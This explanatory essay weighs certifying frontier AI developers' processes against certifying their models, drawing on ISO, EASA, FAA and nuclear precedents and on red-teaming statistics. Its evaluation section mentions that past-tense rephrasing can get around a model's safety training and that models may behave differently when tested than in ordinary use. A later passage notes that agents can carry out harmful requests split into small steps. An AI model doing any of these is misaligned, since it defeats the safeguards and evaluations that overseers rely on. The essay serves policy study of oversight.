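# Certifying frontier AI developers as organisations instead of certifying their models

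## What it means to certify a developer instead of a model

Organisational certification is a proposed form of oversight in which an outside body examines a frontier AI developer and attests to its processes, people and controls. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Model certification, the alternative, is a formal statement that a particular model or system meets stated requirements. Supporters of organisational certification argue that no one can yet check whether a model meets a safety requirement, but an auditor can check how a company tests, guards and releases its models. They usually cite the precedents of nuclear power, where a company needs a licence to operate a reactor, and aviation, where regulators approve the firms that design, make and maintain aircraft.

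### Who issues a certificate, and who checks the issuer

ISO, the international body that publishes standards such as ISO 9001 for quality management, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. According to ISO's *Conformity assessment*, those requirements can come from a published standard, a regulation or a contract. *What is certification?* (2021), published by IAF, then the world association of accreditation bodies, lists products, processes, systems and persons as things that can be certified. A company can therefore hold a certificate for how it runs its factory without holding one for anything the factory makes.

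Buyers easily mistake certification of a company for certification of its products. IAF and ISO tried to prevent this confusion in a 2009 joint statement, *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, which they have since replaced. They wrote that a certified company should be able to provide conforming products consistently, but that its certificate does not guarantee that every product conforms or mean that the product itself is certified. Similarly, an AI developer with a valid certificate for its risk management could release a dangerous model without anything on the certificate being false.

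Outside firms called certification bodies, not ISO, audit companies and issue certificates. ISO addresses its advice on choosing a certification body to the company that wants the certificate, so the audited company picks its auditor. As a check on these firms, accreditation bodies examine whether they are competent and work to international standards. Accreditation is optional, and ISO cautions that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. Global Accreditation Cooperation is at the top of this chain, having taken over the role of IAF and its sister body for laboratories on 1 January 2026, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. The AI part of this system is very new. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, its standard for managing AI within an organisation.

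To certify a company, a certifier mostly examines its management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures, records and reviews the company uses to control a kind of risk. For example, under the rules of EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, an aircraft design firm must write a safety policy and make a single manager accountable for the whole system. It must have a process for finding hazards and reducing their risks, and a channel for reporting incidents. It must also have an independent function that checks whether the firm complies with the rules and whether the system is adequate.

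Every certificate also has a scope statement, which lists the products, sites and activities it covers and is the first thing to read. The certifier has not examined anything outside that scope. Under ISO's vocabulary, which the European railway agency ERA reproduces, a management system can cover the whole organisation or only certain functions or sections. A developer could therefore hold a genuine certificate for one product line while its research division, where the most capable models first run, is not covered.

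### Certificate, licence and approval

Organisational certification is a convenient name for three legal instruments that differ a good deal in force.

A certificate in the narrow sense is usually voluntary. In some industries a law or a customer's contract requires one, as ISO notes, but otherwise a company that loses its certificate can keep operating.

A licence is legal permission to do something that is otherwise forbidden, and the authority can suspend or revoke it. For example, the U.S. Code's *Atomic Energy Licenses* (2015) makes it unlawful, with one narrow exception, to manufacture, possess or use a nuclear facility without a licence from the federal commission. The operator needs the licence before it starts, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

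Aviation's equivalent is the organisation approval, an authority's finding that a company is competent to design, make or maintain aircraft within a stated scope. EASA's *Design Organisations Approvals* explains that the terms of approval set out the type of design work, the categories of product and any limitations. They also grant privileges. The most valuable is that the agency accepts the firm's compliance documents without further verification, so the approval changes how closely the regulator looks at the firm's later work. In return, the firm must obtain the agency's approval for significant changes to its own organisation. An approval is less absolute than a nuclear licence, because EASA says a firm can instead demonstrate its capability by following agreed alternative procedures or by submitting a certification programme for a single project.

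Aviation regulators still certify products as well as the firms that design them. The products listed in a firm's EASA approval are aircraft and engines for which it holds, or has applied for, a separate type certificate. Aviation is therefore not a precedent for certifying AI developers instead of their models.

### Safety culture, decoupling and drift

Auditors can read a procedure, but whether people follow it under pressure depends on safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that shape how people in an organisation treat safety when it takes extra time or money. In its guidance, EASA asks design firms to develop such a culture throughout the organisation, with all personnel as active contributors, and warns against leaving safety to one person or a small group. The rules also require training, communication and a reporting system, which an inspector can verify more easily than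 the habits themselves.

A developer's conduct can fail to match its certificate in two ways. Decoupling is a gap between documented and actual practice that exists from the day the certifier issues the certificate. For example, a developer's handbook may call for a safety review before each release, while staff routinely fill in the review form afterwards. Drift is a gap that opens later, as practice changes while the certificate stays in force. For example, the reviews may have been real when the auditor came, but shrunk to a half-hour call after a year of competitive releases. A more thorough first audit might catch decoupling, but it would not address drift, which calls for repeat visits or a duty on the company to report changes in how it works.

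### What brings a company in, and what the scheme examines

Much of the debate about "regulating models" versus "regulating companies" conflates two choices. One is the trigger, the fact that brings a company under a scheme. The other is the substance, which is what the scheme then examines or requires. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) separate the two in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, and the distinction matters because a scheme can combine any trigger with any substance.

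Rules that target models usually apply above a threshold of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Bullock and colleagues (2024) compare several such thresholds in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, changed its definition as it moved through the legislature. The version the state Senate passed in May covered any model that was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or was likely to perform as well as one trained at that level in 2024, so it would have covered smaller models as training methods improved. The final version required both more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million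 in training cost, so large models would have fallen outside it as computing got cheaper. Bullock and colleagues point out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

A company trigger is based on characteristics of the firm, such as its spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one.

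Rules can be triggered by a model or by its developer, and regulators can then examine either one, which gives four combinations. A bill before Congress in 2025 clearly uses the model for both. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models above a compute threshold would have to hand over code, weights and training data on request for evaluation, and could not deploy the model unless they complied. Ball and Ramakrishnan sketch a hybrid in which a single model above 10²⁶ operations would bring all of a developer's risky activities under the rules, including those unrelated to that model.

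Their paper also includes an example in which a company's spending triggers duties that apply to its models. A company above the spending line would have to publish an up-to-date "model spec", a document setting out how the model should behave, for every model it offers the public. This is the loosest fit of the four examples, since publishing a spec does not involve anyone testing the model against it. The nearest case of a spending trigger that leads to an examination of the company is *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress. Under the bill, a licensed outside organisation would assess a very large developer's risk framework, governance and monitoring.

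| | The scheme examines the model | The scheme examines the company |
|---|---|---|
| **Training compute brings the company in** | 2025 bill in Congress: evaluation of each covered model, no deployment without compliance | Ball and Ramakrishnan's hybrid: one large model puts the developer's activities as a whole under the rules |
| **Spending brings the company in** | Ball and Ramakrishnan's model spec duty for every public model | FRONTIER Act: outside assessment of very large developers |

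Actual bills mix regulation of companies with regulation of models. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its AI spending over the preceding 36 months, including that of its affiliates, determines whether it moves into a higher tier. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, lists duties of both kinds, including model cards, which summarise individual models, as well as independent audits and risk-management frameworks. The label "entity-based" is therefore not very informative, because a law can select companies by their size without regulating their internal workings.

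### One developer over one year

Suppose a developer releases three models in a year, in February, June and October. Every month its engineers change the tools the models can use, such as web browsing or running code, and adjust the filters that block dangerous requests. Meanwhile, the company uses a stronger, unreleased model internally to write software and run experiments.

A model certificate issued in February covers the February model with the tools and filters it had that month. By April the public is using a different system. Whether the certificate still holds depends on what counts as a new model, and no one has a good definition. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that developers also make models by fine-tuning and combining existing ones. A rule that caught every minor tweak would be unworkable, while a looser rule could miss the change that mattered. The final text of SB 1047 tried to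 set a numerical threshold, counting a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Adding a filter or a browsing tool would fall far below that threshold, however much it changed what users could get the system to do.

To certify a developer, an auditor would look at how the company decides which of the monthly changes need fresh testing, who makes that decision, and whether there are records of them making it. Aviation already has a form of this, since an approved design firm can obtain the privilege of approving minor changes itself. That privilege depends on an agreed line between minor and major changes, which AI does not yet have.

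| During the year | What a model certificate would cover | What a developer certificate would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Three public releases | Each model separately, in the version examined | The testing and release procedure behind all three, with no finding on any one of them |
| Monthly changes to tools and filters | Nothing beyond the examined version, unless the certifier comes back | The rule for deciding which changes need new tests, and the records of its use |
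| An unreleased model at work inside the company | Nothing, if the scheme applies only on release | Access limits, monitoring and security for internal use, if the scope includes it |
| Staff vetting and protection of research secrets | Nothing | The company's controls, if the scope includes them |
| A dangerous capability in the October model | The results of whatever tests the certifier ran | The company's plan for finding such a capability and responding to it |

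The right-hand column is broader, but every entry in it concerns the models only indirectly. A good test of the October model, if one existed, would reveal more about whether that model could help an attacker. Two of the entries also depend entirely on the certificate's scope. A developer certificate that covered only the commercial service would miss the internal model completely, as would a certificate tied to release.

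### From licensing calls to the entity proposal

Calls to license frontier AI came before anyone had worked out exactly what should be licensed. In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out three building blocks in *Frontier AI Regulation*: safety standards, registration and reporting to keep regulators informed, and ways to secure compliance. The 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They thought voluntary certification might help but would probably be insufficient without government involvement. They discussed giving a supervisory authority the power to impose penalties, or requiring licences to deploy frontier models and potentially to develop them. Developers would bear the duties, but the proposed assessments mostly concerned the model, including its dangerous capabilities, how controllable it was and how outside experts evaluated it.

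Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a bipartisan framework that year that included licensing for advanced models. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) then considered whether a licence should attach to the data centre, to the training of a model or to its deployment, and whether one licence should cover the whole process or each stage should need its own. In Smith's illustration, Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would apply for one licence to train a model there and another to release it. Some of his suggested conditions concerned the company, such as information security and programmes against insider threats, while others concerned the model, including a demonstration that it would behave safely. But Smith also described the science of AI evaluation as being in its infancy. This left it unclear how any applicant could demonstrate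 that a model was safe, and the case for examining the company starts from that difficulty.

SB 1047, which failed in 2024, used a compute trigger. In July 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed basing regulation on the company instead, partly because they thought training compute was becoming a worse guide to which models were dangerous. The company's spending would be the main trigger, and regulation would mainly cover its procedures and activities. They did not specify the company's duties, but listed possibilities without endorsing them, from simple disclosure to independent safety auditors to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants. Certification is one way to fill in their scheme, but they did not commit to it.

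Congress has since drawn on both approaches. The FRONTIER Act reached the House and went to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators wanted a draft that would place a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block an unsafe model, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

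## The argument for certifying the developer, and its weak points

The argument for certifying developers has three premises. First, no one can check whether a frontier model conforms to a safety requirement. Second, an auditor can check whether a company manages its risks soundly. Third, a company that manages its risks soundly will produce acceptably safe models. If the first premise is false, there is much less reason to examine the company. If the second or third is false, a certificate is weak evidence that the company's models are safe.

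Regulators in other industries have reasoned in a similar way. US meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules that required meat and poultry firms to analyse their own processes, identify the points where they could control contamination, set a limit for each point and record whether they stayed within it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) uses these rules to illustrate a choice between three types of regulation. A regulator can require a particular technology, require a level of performance, or require firms to plan and manage their own risks. Performance rules are usually more cost-effective than technology rules because firms can look for the cheapest way to comply, but the government must be able to measure the result. When measurement is very difficult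 or expensive, and firms differ too much for one rule to suit them all, requiring firms to manage their own risks can be the better option.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply this reasoning to AI. They think that a narrow product such as an AI-assisted car brake could still take the ordinary test for brakes, but that a general-purpose model has too many uses for any uniform performance test. They would require AI firms to document what their systems are for, look for ways the systems could fail, act on what they find and keep their plan for managing these risks up to date, possibly with outside audits.

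### What tests of a model can establish

A conformity test needs a pass mark, and frontier AI has no agreed one. Toner and Fist, who ran a series of workshops on frontier AI regulation in 2023, thought it was premature to write model assessments into law because there was no agreement on which assessments to run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, notes that there is still no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision about how much risk to accept before a release. Even a perfect measurement of a model's risk would therefore not settle whether the model should pass.

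Measurements are also far from perfect, because testers cannot be sure they have drawn out everything a model can do. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's failure rate under attack depends on the attacker's knowledge, skill, strategy and number of attempts. A finite set of tests cannot cover every plausible attack, so a clean result from red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, is mainly evidence about the attacks they tried. For example, researchers have found that putting a harmful request in the past tense can get around a model's safety training. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

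Good benchmark scores do not reliably predict good performance in real use either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which models fine-tuned to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were still similar to those of more reliable models.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change a tester's mind. Suppose a model produces harmful output either at some rate *p* or at half that rate, and the tester wants to know which. If *n* independent prompts produce no harm at all, the odds of the worse possibility shrink by this factor:

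[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, and a harm rate of 1 in 100, the factor is about 0.07, so a tester who started at even odds would put the chance of the worse possibility at about 7%. If the harm rate is 1 in 1,000, the factor is 0.77 and the chance only falls to 44%. At 1 in 100,000, the chance stays at almost exactly 50%. Running more prompts helps, but if the harm is rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds. Kaur does not claim to know whether any particular category of harm, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because no one has good figures for the true rates.

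Skilled attackers can test a model better than a fixed list of prompts can. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-teaming campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed campaign then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The strength of that evidence depends on both success rates. If a campaign succeeds equally often against safe and dangerous models, its failure is no evidence that a model is safe.

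Models can therefore be checked for some purposes. Tests work well for common harms, and they can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than that it is safe. As *The Illusion of Evaluation* notes, one verified case of a model giving usable help with a chemical weapon may justify restricting access, even if no one knows how often it would happen. Tests can also help a developer choose between two configurations, as long as the measurements are comparable. Kaur cites earlier work by Chouldechova and colleagues, who found that red-teaming results from different systems rarely meet the conditions for a valid comparison. But a developer that gave the same attackers the same budget and scored their results in the same way could learn whether its June model was easier to misuse than its February one, even without an agreed pass mark.

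I think only a narrower premise is defensible, namely that current tests cannot show that a model is free of rare, catastrophic failures. Those are the failures that most worry supporters of frontier regulation.

### Risks that are not properties of a model

Ball and Ramakrishnan have two main reasons for preferring to regulate the company, and only one is about what a regulator should examine.

Their first reason is that training compute is becoming a worse way to identify dangerous models. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by working through a problem before responding. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly below the threshold in California's SB 1047. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, makes a similar point about laws in several countries, whose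 drafters assumed that developers would make progress mainly by training on more data with more computing power. The laws fit less well when progress comes from reasoning at the time of use.

Training compute is also getting harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include computing that a developer uses to generate artificial training data, to repeat part of a training run that failed, or to let a model keep learning after release. They don't think lawmakers can easily avoid the problem by making dangerous capabilities the trigger instead. No one agrees on how to measure those capabilities, and developers would have an incentive not to look for them.

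Their second reason concerns what a scheme should examine. Some risks at a frontier developer are not properties of any model. A foreign government might steal an algorithmic secret and use it to build powerful models of its own. An employee might sabotage the systems the company relies on for safety. The company might quietly abolish an internal body meant to guard against such things. Using a model internally, for example to trade on financial markets, creates risks that depend partly on the staff and other systems involved. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass a test on its own, but together they could be a serious threat.

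Supporters of certifying developers compare them to banks instead of drug companies. After a drug company ships a pill, its later conduct usually doesn't make that pill more dangerous, but a bank's products can suddenly become risky if the bank's processes fail. A widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, because its safety depends on the developer continuing to monitor it and respond to new attacks. The comparison seems fair for models that a developer runs on its own servers. It is weaker for models whose weights anyone can download, since the developer has much less control over them after release.

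*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the auditor's side. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among its many authors, so the two papers are not fully independent. The central idea of *Frontier AI Auditing* is the "abstraction error", in which an auditor is right about the part of a company they examined but wrong to treat it as a guide to the whole. The paper describes four kinds.

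- **Portfolio blindness.** A developer has many models and systems at once, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor might correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled and miss a riskier system elsewhere.
- **Configuration drift.** Changes to a model's tools, filters or routing can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks.
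- **Unsafe combinations of safe parts.** A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it as part of an agent that carries out a long chain of smaller steps. The reverse is also possible, since strong controls can keep the risk from a worrying model low.
- **Uneven security boundaries.** A company might protect its public service well but leave its model weights or research code exposed. Thieves could then run the stolen model without any of the public service's safeguards. At least two frontier AI companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen.

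All four are reasons to distrust a conclusion about a company drawn from one model. However, an organisational certificate with a narrow scope can mislead readers in the same ways. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the models too, together with systems, computing hardware and governance, much as aviation regulators approve both a company and its products.

### Companies that escape the scheme

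A scheme that examines companies has to decide which ones to include, and a developer might try to stay out. It could, for example, divide its research spending among several legal entities so that none of them crossed the scheme's threshold. Similarly, Toner and Fist note that many people and businesses split large transactions into smaller ones because US financial institutions have to report those above $10,000.

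Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has often dealt with this kind of evasion. Courts can sometimes look past a company to its owners, or treat related companies as one in a bankruptcy. Labour and banking law have tests for whether nominally separate firms are really under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also say the US has only five to ten frontier developers, so an attempt to split one up would be obvious. This answer seems adequate for a developer that hides spending in its own subsidiaries. It would help less if one company trained a model and an unrelated company adapted and sold it, because tests of common control would not treat the two as one, and a certificate for either would cover only its own part of the work.

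The more serious problem is that dangerous models could come from companies that no one thinks of as frontier developers. If capabilities spread quickly, a model well behind the frontier might still help someone build a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they do not have a very good answer. If the number of such companies were manageable, lawmakers could write a separate scheme for them. Otherwise, governments might consider strict limits on who can possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination. Ball and Ramakrishnan also recommend making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

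Their main reply is that the most advanced developers would still need oversight, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear there first. I think this is a convincing reason to have a scheme, but it does not make the scheme sufficient. Even a certified developer's models could end up outside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, and other people can remove the safeguards and run the model where no one is monitoring it.

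### Whether an auditor can check a company

Auditors can check some parts of a company fairly well, and security is the clearest case. In 2023 Toner and Fist thought that rules against model theft were the closest to being ready, because standards for secure software and information security already existed. An auditor can test whether a former employee's account still opens the store of model weights without needing a theory of AI safety.

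It may also be possible to test whether the people in charge understand the risks they are accepting. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes exercises built around a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In one exercise, decision-makers rank the properties of the system that the argument depends on most, and pass if their ranking matches the safety case's analysis or they can defend the difference. In another, they have to find and explain every planted flaw. Each exercise leaves a record for auditors. The exercises would reveal more than a signed form, although someone who fully understands a risk may still decide to take it.

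Other aspects of a company are much harder to judge. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that management-based regulation suffers because it is unclear what "good management" is. When regulators cannot say what they are looking for, they may settle for requiring a plan. Massachusetts, for example, required large users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, and to have an authorised planner certify each one. But the law did not require firms to follow their plans, so a factory could meet the planning requirement without changing how it operated.

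Assessors of AI may be tempted to accept documents as proof of practice as well. *AgentStripes* (2026) sets out a scheme for grading the maturity of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. *AgentStripes* acknowledges that a developer can raise an agent's rating by describing mechanisms that do not exist, because the scheme gives some credit for documentation. The scheme gives less credit for documents than for stronger evidence, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. It grades agents, not companies, but an auditor who relied on a developer's written procedures would have the same problem.

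The auditor is also at a disadvantage, because developers know far more than outsiders about their training data, internal test results and safety problems. According to Brundage and colleagues, audits with limited access can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. They propose four AI Assurance Levels and say the two highest, which are meant to address deception, are not yet feasible.

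Checking a company is easier than proving a model safe, but mostly where the requirement is concrete. An auditor can find out who has access to the weights or whether a review took place, but would find it much harder to tell whether the reviewers would have stopped a profitable release.

### From a sound company to a safe model

The least certain part of the argument is the assumption that well-managed companies produce safe models. Without it, even an auditor who could reliably identify well-managed companies could not conclude that their models were safe.

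A meat plant can measure the temperature at which it cooks its meat, and food scientists know what temperature kills the bacteria. AI developers have few controls with such a well-established effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence that AI risk management works in practice, partly because there is too little incident reporting and monitoring to tell. In July 2026, the preliminary report of the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities (United Nations, 2026). *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) reports the panel's finding that no one can currently guarantee that AI will not cause such harm. If so, a conscientious developer could follow the best available practice and still release a dangerous model.

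Good management can still help a company that does not know how dangerous its model is. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons, so they added safeguards before releasing them. A company with no procedure for assessing that risk would have had less reason to add safeguards. Outside review might also help. Coglianese and Crum discuss a self-driving car that killed a woman crossing a dark Arizona street in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her consistently. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plans might have asked for more testing at night. This is speculation about a single accident, but it shows how examining a company's process could make its product safer.

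They also cite studies from other industries in which toxic air pollution and foodborne illness fell after governments required firms to plan for those risks, but caution that good results are never guaranteed. So it is reasonable to expect a sound developer's models to be safer than a careless one's, but they may still not be acceptably safe. Safeguards on current models make misuse harder, but users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

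The argument also has a circularity problem. Judging a safety process requires some measure of its results, so if no one can tell which models are safe, it is hard to see how anyone could learn which processes produce safe models. *AgentStripes* acknowledges that no one has shown that its maturity levels predict outcomes. An auditor could confirm that a developer does everything on a list without knowing whether doing so makes its models safer.

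Supporters of certification can partly answer this by arguing that the measure does not have to be perfect. The US meat rules let government inspectors take their own samples as well as review a firm's plan. Similarly, an auditor could rerun some of a developer's model tests to check the results. If one developer's models repeatedly failed in ways that its own tests had missed, that would be evidence against its process, even if no single test could certify a model. Auditors can also judge a security process by trying to break in.

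But this answer works best for failures that are common enough to observe. A developer that is good at preventing everyday errors may not be good at preventing a rare catastrophe. Kaur compares this to medicine, where researchers sometimes measure a substitute, such as a blood test result, instead of the outcome they care about. The substitute is only useful if it predicts that outcome in the patients concerned. Common failures would have to predict rare ones in the same way, and I know of no evidence that they do.

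Supporters of certifying developers make their most convincing case against testing models when the harms are rare and catastrophic, but those are also the harms for which it is hardest to show that a good process works. This problem matters less for theft and sabotage, because an auditor can test the relevant controls directly.

### How much a certificate should change an outsider's mind

A simple calculation shows what a certificate would need in order to be informative. Suppose that half of all developers are sound and that 95% of the sound ones pass the audit. How confident should an outsider be in a developer that has passed? It depends mostly on how many unsound developers also pass. If 70% of them do, the calculation is:

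(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70) ≈ 0.58

The certificate has raised the outsider's confidence only from 50% to 58%. If only 20% of unsound developers passed, that confidence would be about 83%. Making this stricter audit easier for sound developers to pass would hardly help, because confidence would stay at about 83% even if all of them passed.

The outsider's initial estimate matters too. If they already thought that 80% of developers were sound, a pass in the lenient audit would raise their confidence in a developer to only 84%. People may have a lot of confidence in a well-regarded company with a certificate, but most of it could come from the company's reputation.

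Failing an audit is more informative than passing one, at least with these numbers. Only 5% of sound developers fail, so a developer that fails has about a 14% chance of being sound under the lenient audit and about a 6% chance under the strict one. A scheme that published its refusals would therefore be more useful than one that only listed the companies that passed.

A certificate also becomes less reliable over time. Suppose that a fifth of the sound developers become unsound each year, none of the unsound ones improve, and no one notices. An outsider's confidence in a developer that passed the strict audit then falls from 83% to 66% after one year, 53% after two and 42% after three. By then the outsider is less confident than before the first audit, although the certificate is unchanged.

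Repeating the strict audit after one year would raise confidence in a developer that passed again from 66% to about 90%, provided that having passed before doesn't make an unsound developer more likely to pass. That assumption is probably too optimistic, because a company whose paperwork fooled the auditor once may well do so again. If every developer that was unsound from the start passed the second time, while newly unsound ones still had a 20% chance of passing, confidence would rise only to about 75%. Repeat audits therefore work better against drift than against decoupling.

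The calculation so far covers only whether the developer is sound. To judge its models, an outsider also needs to know how much safer a sound developer's models are. Suppose a new model has a 90% chance of being acceptably safe if it comes from a sound developer and a 60% chance if it comes from an unsound one. If half of developers are sound and the outsider has no certificate to go on, the chance that a given model is acceptably safe is 75%.

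| | Lenient audit (70% of unsound developers pass) | Strict audit (20% of unsound developers pass) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a developer is sound if it passes | 58% | 83% |
| Chance that a developer is sound if it fails | 14% | 6% |
| Chance that a developer is sound three years after passing, with unnoticed decay | 29% | 42% |
| Chance that a newly certified developer's next model is acceptably safe | 77% | 85% |

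The strict audit raised confidence in the developer by 33 percentage points but confidence in its next model by only 10. The second increase always equals the first multiplied by the gap between sound and unsound developers' models, which is 30 points in this example. If the gap were 10 points, the strict certificate would raise confidence in the model by about 3 points.

All of these inputs are invented, and the important ones would be hard to measure. To find out how many unsound developers pass an audit, someone would need another way to identify them. To estimate the gap in safety, they would need to know which models were safe.

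## How aviation and nuclear regulators approve organisations

Aviation and nuclear regulators require a company to prove its competence before it may do certain work, and they also examine the aircraft or the reactor. How much of this precedent applies to AI depends on how regulators combine the two examinations.

### What a European design firm must have in place

Part 21 of EU aviation law covers design and production. Under point 21.A.239, a firm seeking EASA approval must run a design management system with two elements, and one manager is accountable for both. The safety management element deals with hazards from the firm's own activities. The design assurance element, which deals with the aircraft, includes a system for controlling every design, change and repair within the firm's terms of approval, and a group responsible for making sure those designs meet the applicable rules.

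Part 21 also requires two internal checks. The first is independent verification of technical evidence. If an engineer calculates that a bracket will bear its load, a second engineer who had no part in the calculation must approve the document. EASA expects these verification engineers to sign every document that the firm uses to show compliance, including test programmes and data. The other check is independent monitoring, in which internal auditors examine whether the firm follows its procedures, such as the second engineer's review, and whether those procedures are adequate. The auditors report to the accountable manager.

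An AI developer could copy both roles by having a verifier from outside the evaluation team re-examine the evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and an internal auditor check that these re-examinations took place. The auditor's job would be much the same as in aviation, but the verifier's would be harder because an aircraft engineer compares the evidence with a published requirement, and few such requirements exist for AI.

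EASA takes about a year and a half on average to investigate an applicant. Its team first checks the firm's handbook for missing essentials, then reviews each core process in detail. It then visits the firm at least once to see whether staff work as the handbook describes, and interviews managers and verification engineers. The firm must also prepare sample certification projects and run internal audits, so that the team has some evidence of the system in use.

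The approval has no expiry date and remains valid as long as the firm complies with the rules, accepts investigations and can show that it still has satisfactory control of its design work. When EASA finds a breach, the firm must identify the root cause, propose a remedy and show that it has carried out the remedy within an agreed period. EASA can also revoke the approval.

The duty to get EASA's approval before making significant changes to the organisation may be the most useful rule for AI, because it addresses drift between audits. EASA's guidance counts the following as significant:

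- a new head of the design organisation, safety manager or chief of independent monitoring
- different reporting lines between senior safety staff and the head of the organisation
- a change in the principles for classifying design changes as major or minor
- a "substantial reduction in the number and/or experience of personnel"

Under a similar rule, a frontier developer would have to ask its regulator before it dissolved a safety team or put that team under the managers responsible for product launches. A company that bought the developer would not automatically acquire its approval either. EASA allows a transfer only when the organisation stays effectively the same after a change of ownership.

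### What the approval allows, and what EASA keeps

Point 21.A.263 lists the privileges an approved firm can hold. The firm can decide for itself which changes to a certified design count as minor, and it can approve those changes. Depending on its terms of approval, it may also approve certain major changes and repairs, issue permits to fly for certain aircraft, and issue some supplemental type certificates, which cover modifications to an existing design. EASA expects the firm to record every classification decision, justify the difficult ones and keep the records where inspectors can easily sample them.

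None of these privileges lets a firm issue the type certificate for a new aircraft, the formal finding that its design meets the safety requirements. The firm must get that certificate from EASA, and it normally needs organisation approval to apply.

EASA doesn't require organisation approval for designers of piston engines, simple propellers, balloons, or uncomplicated aeroplanes weighing no more than 2,000 kg. European regulators therefore add organisation approval as products become more complex. An approved firm still needs a type certificate to put a new airliner into passenger service.

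### Company employees who act for the FAA

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some of its own powers to a group of a design firm's employees, whereas EASA recognises the firm itself as competent. The U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates* lets the FAA delegate the examination, testing and inspection needed for a certificate, as well as the issuing of the certificate, to a qualified private person. The FAA says it does this because it lacks the resources to do all the work of an expanding industry itself.

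A company receives these powers through an Organization Designation Authorization, or ODA. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005) requires an applicant to have enough facilities, staff and relevant experience, and the FAA must see a need for the delegation. The company writes a procedures manual listing the tasks it wants to perform, which the FAA must approve before granting the authorisation.

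Only a designated "ODA unit" within the company, which can be as small as two people, may perform those tasks. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* explains that unit members are legally distinct from the company while they do delegated work, and must act independently of it. They are still its employees, so the rules require the company to give them enough authority and to keep other duties and interference from affecting their delegated work. A 2024 law also added ethics training for them, according to the FAA's *N 8100.20*.

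The FAA's rules on organisational change are stricter than Europe's in one respect. A company must tell the FAA within 48 hours about any change that could affect its ability to meet the requirements. If a change of staff, facilities or structure might affect the unit's ability to perform a task, no member of the unit may perform that task until the FAA approves the change.

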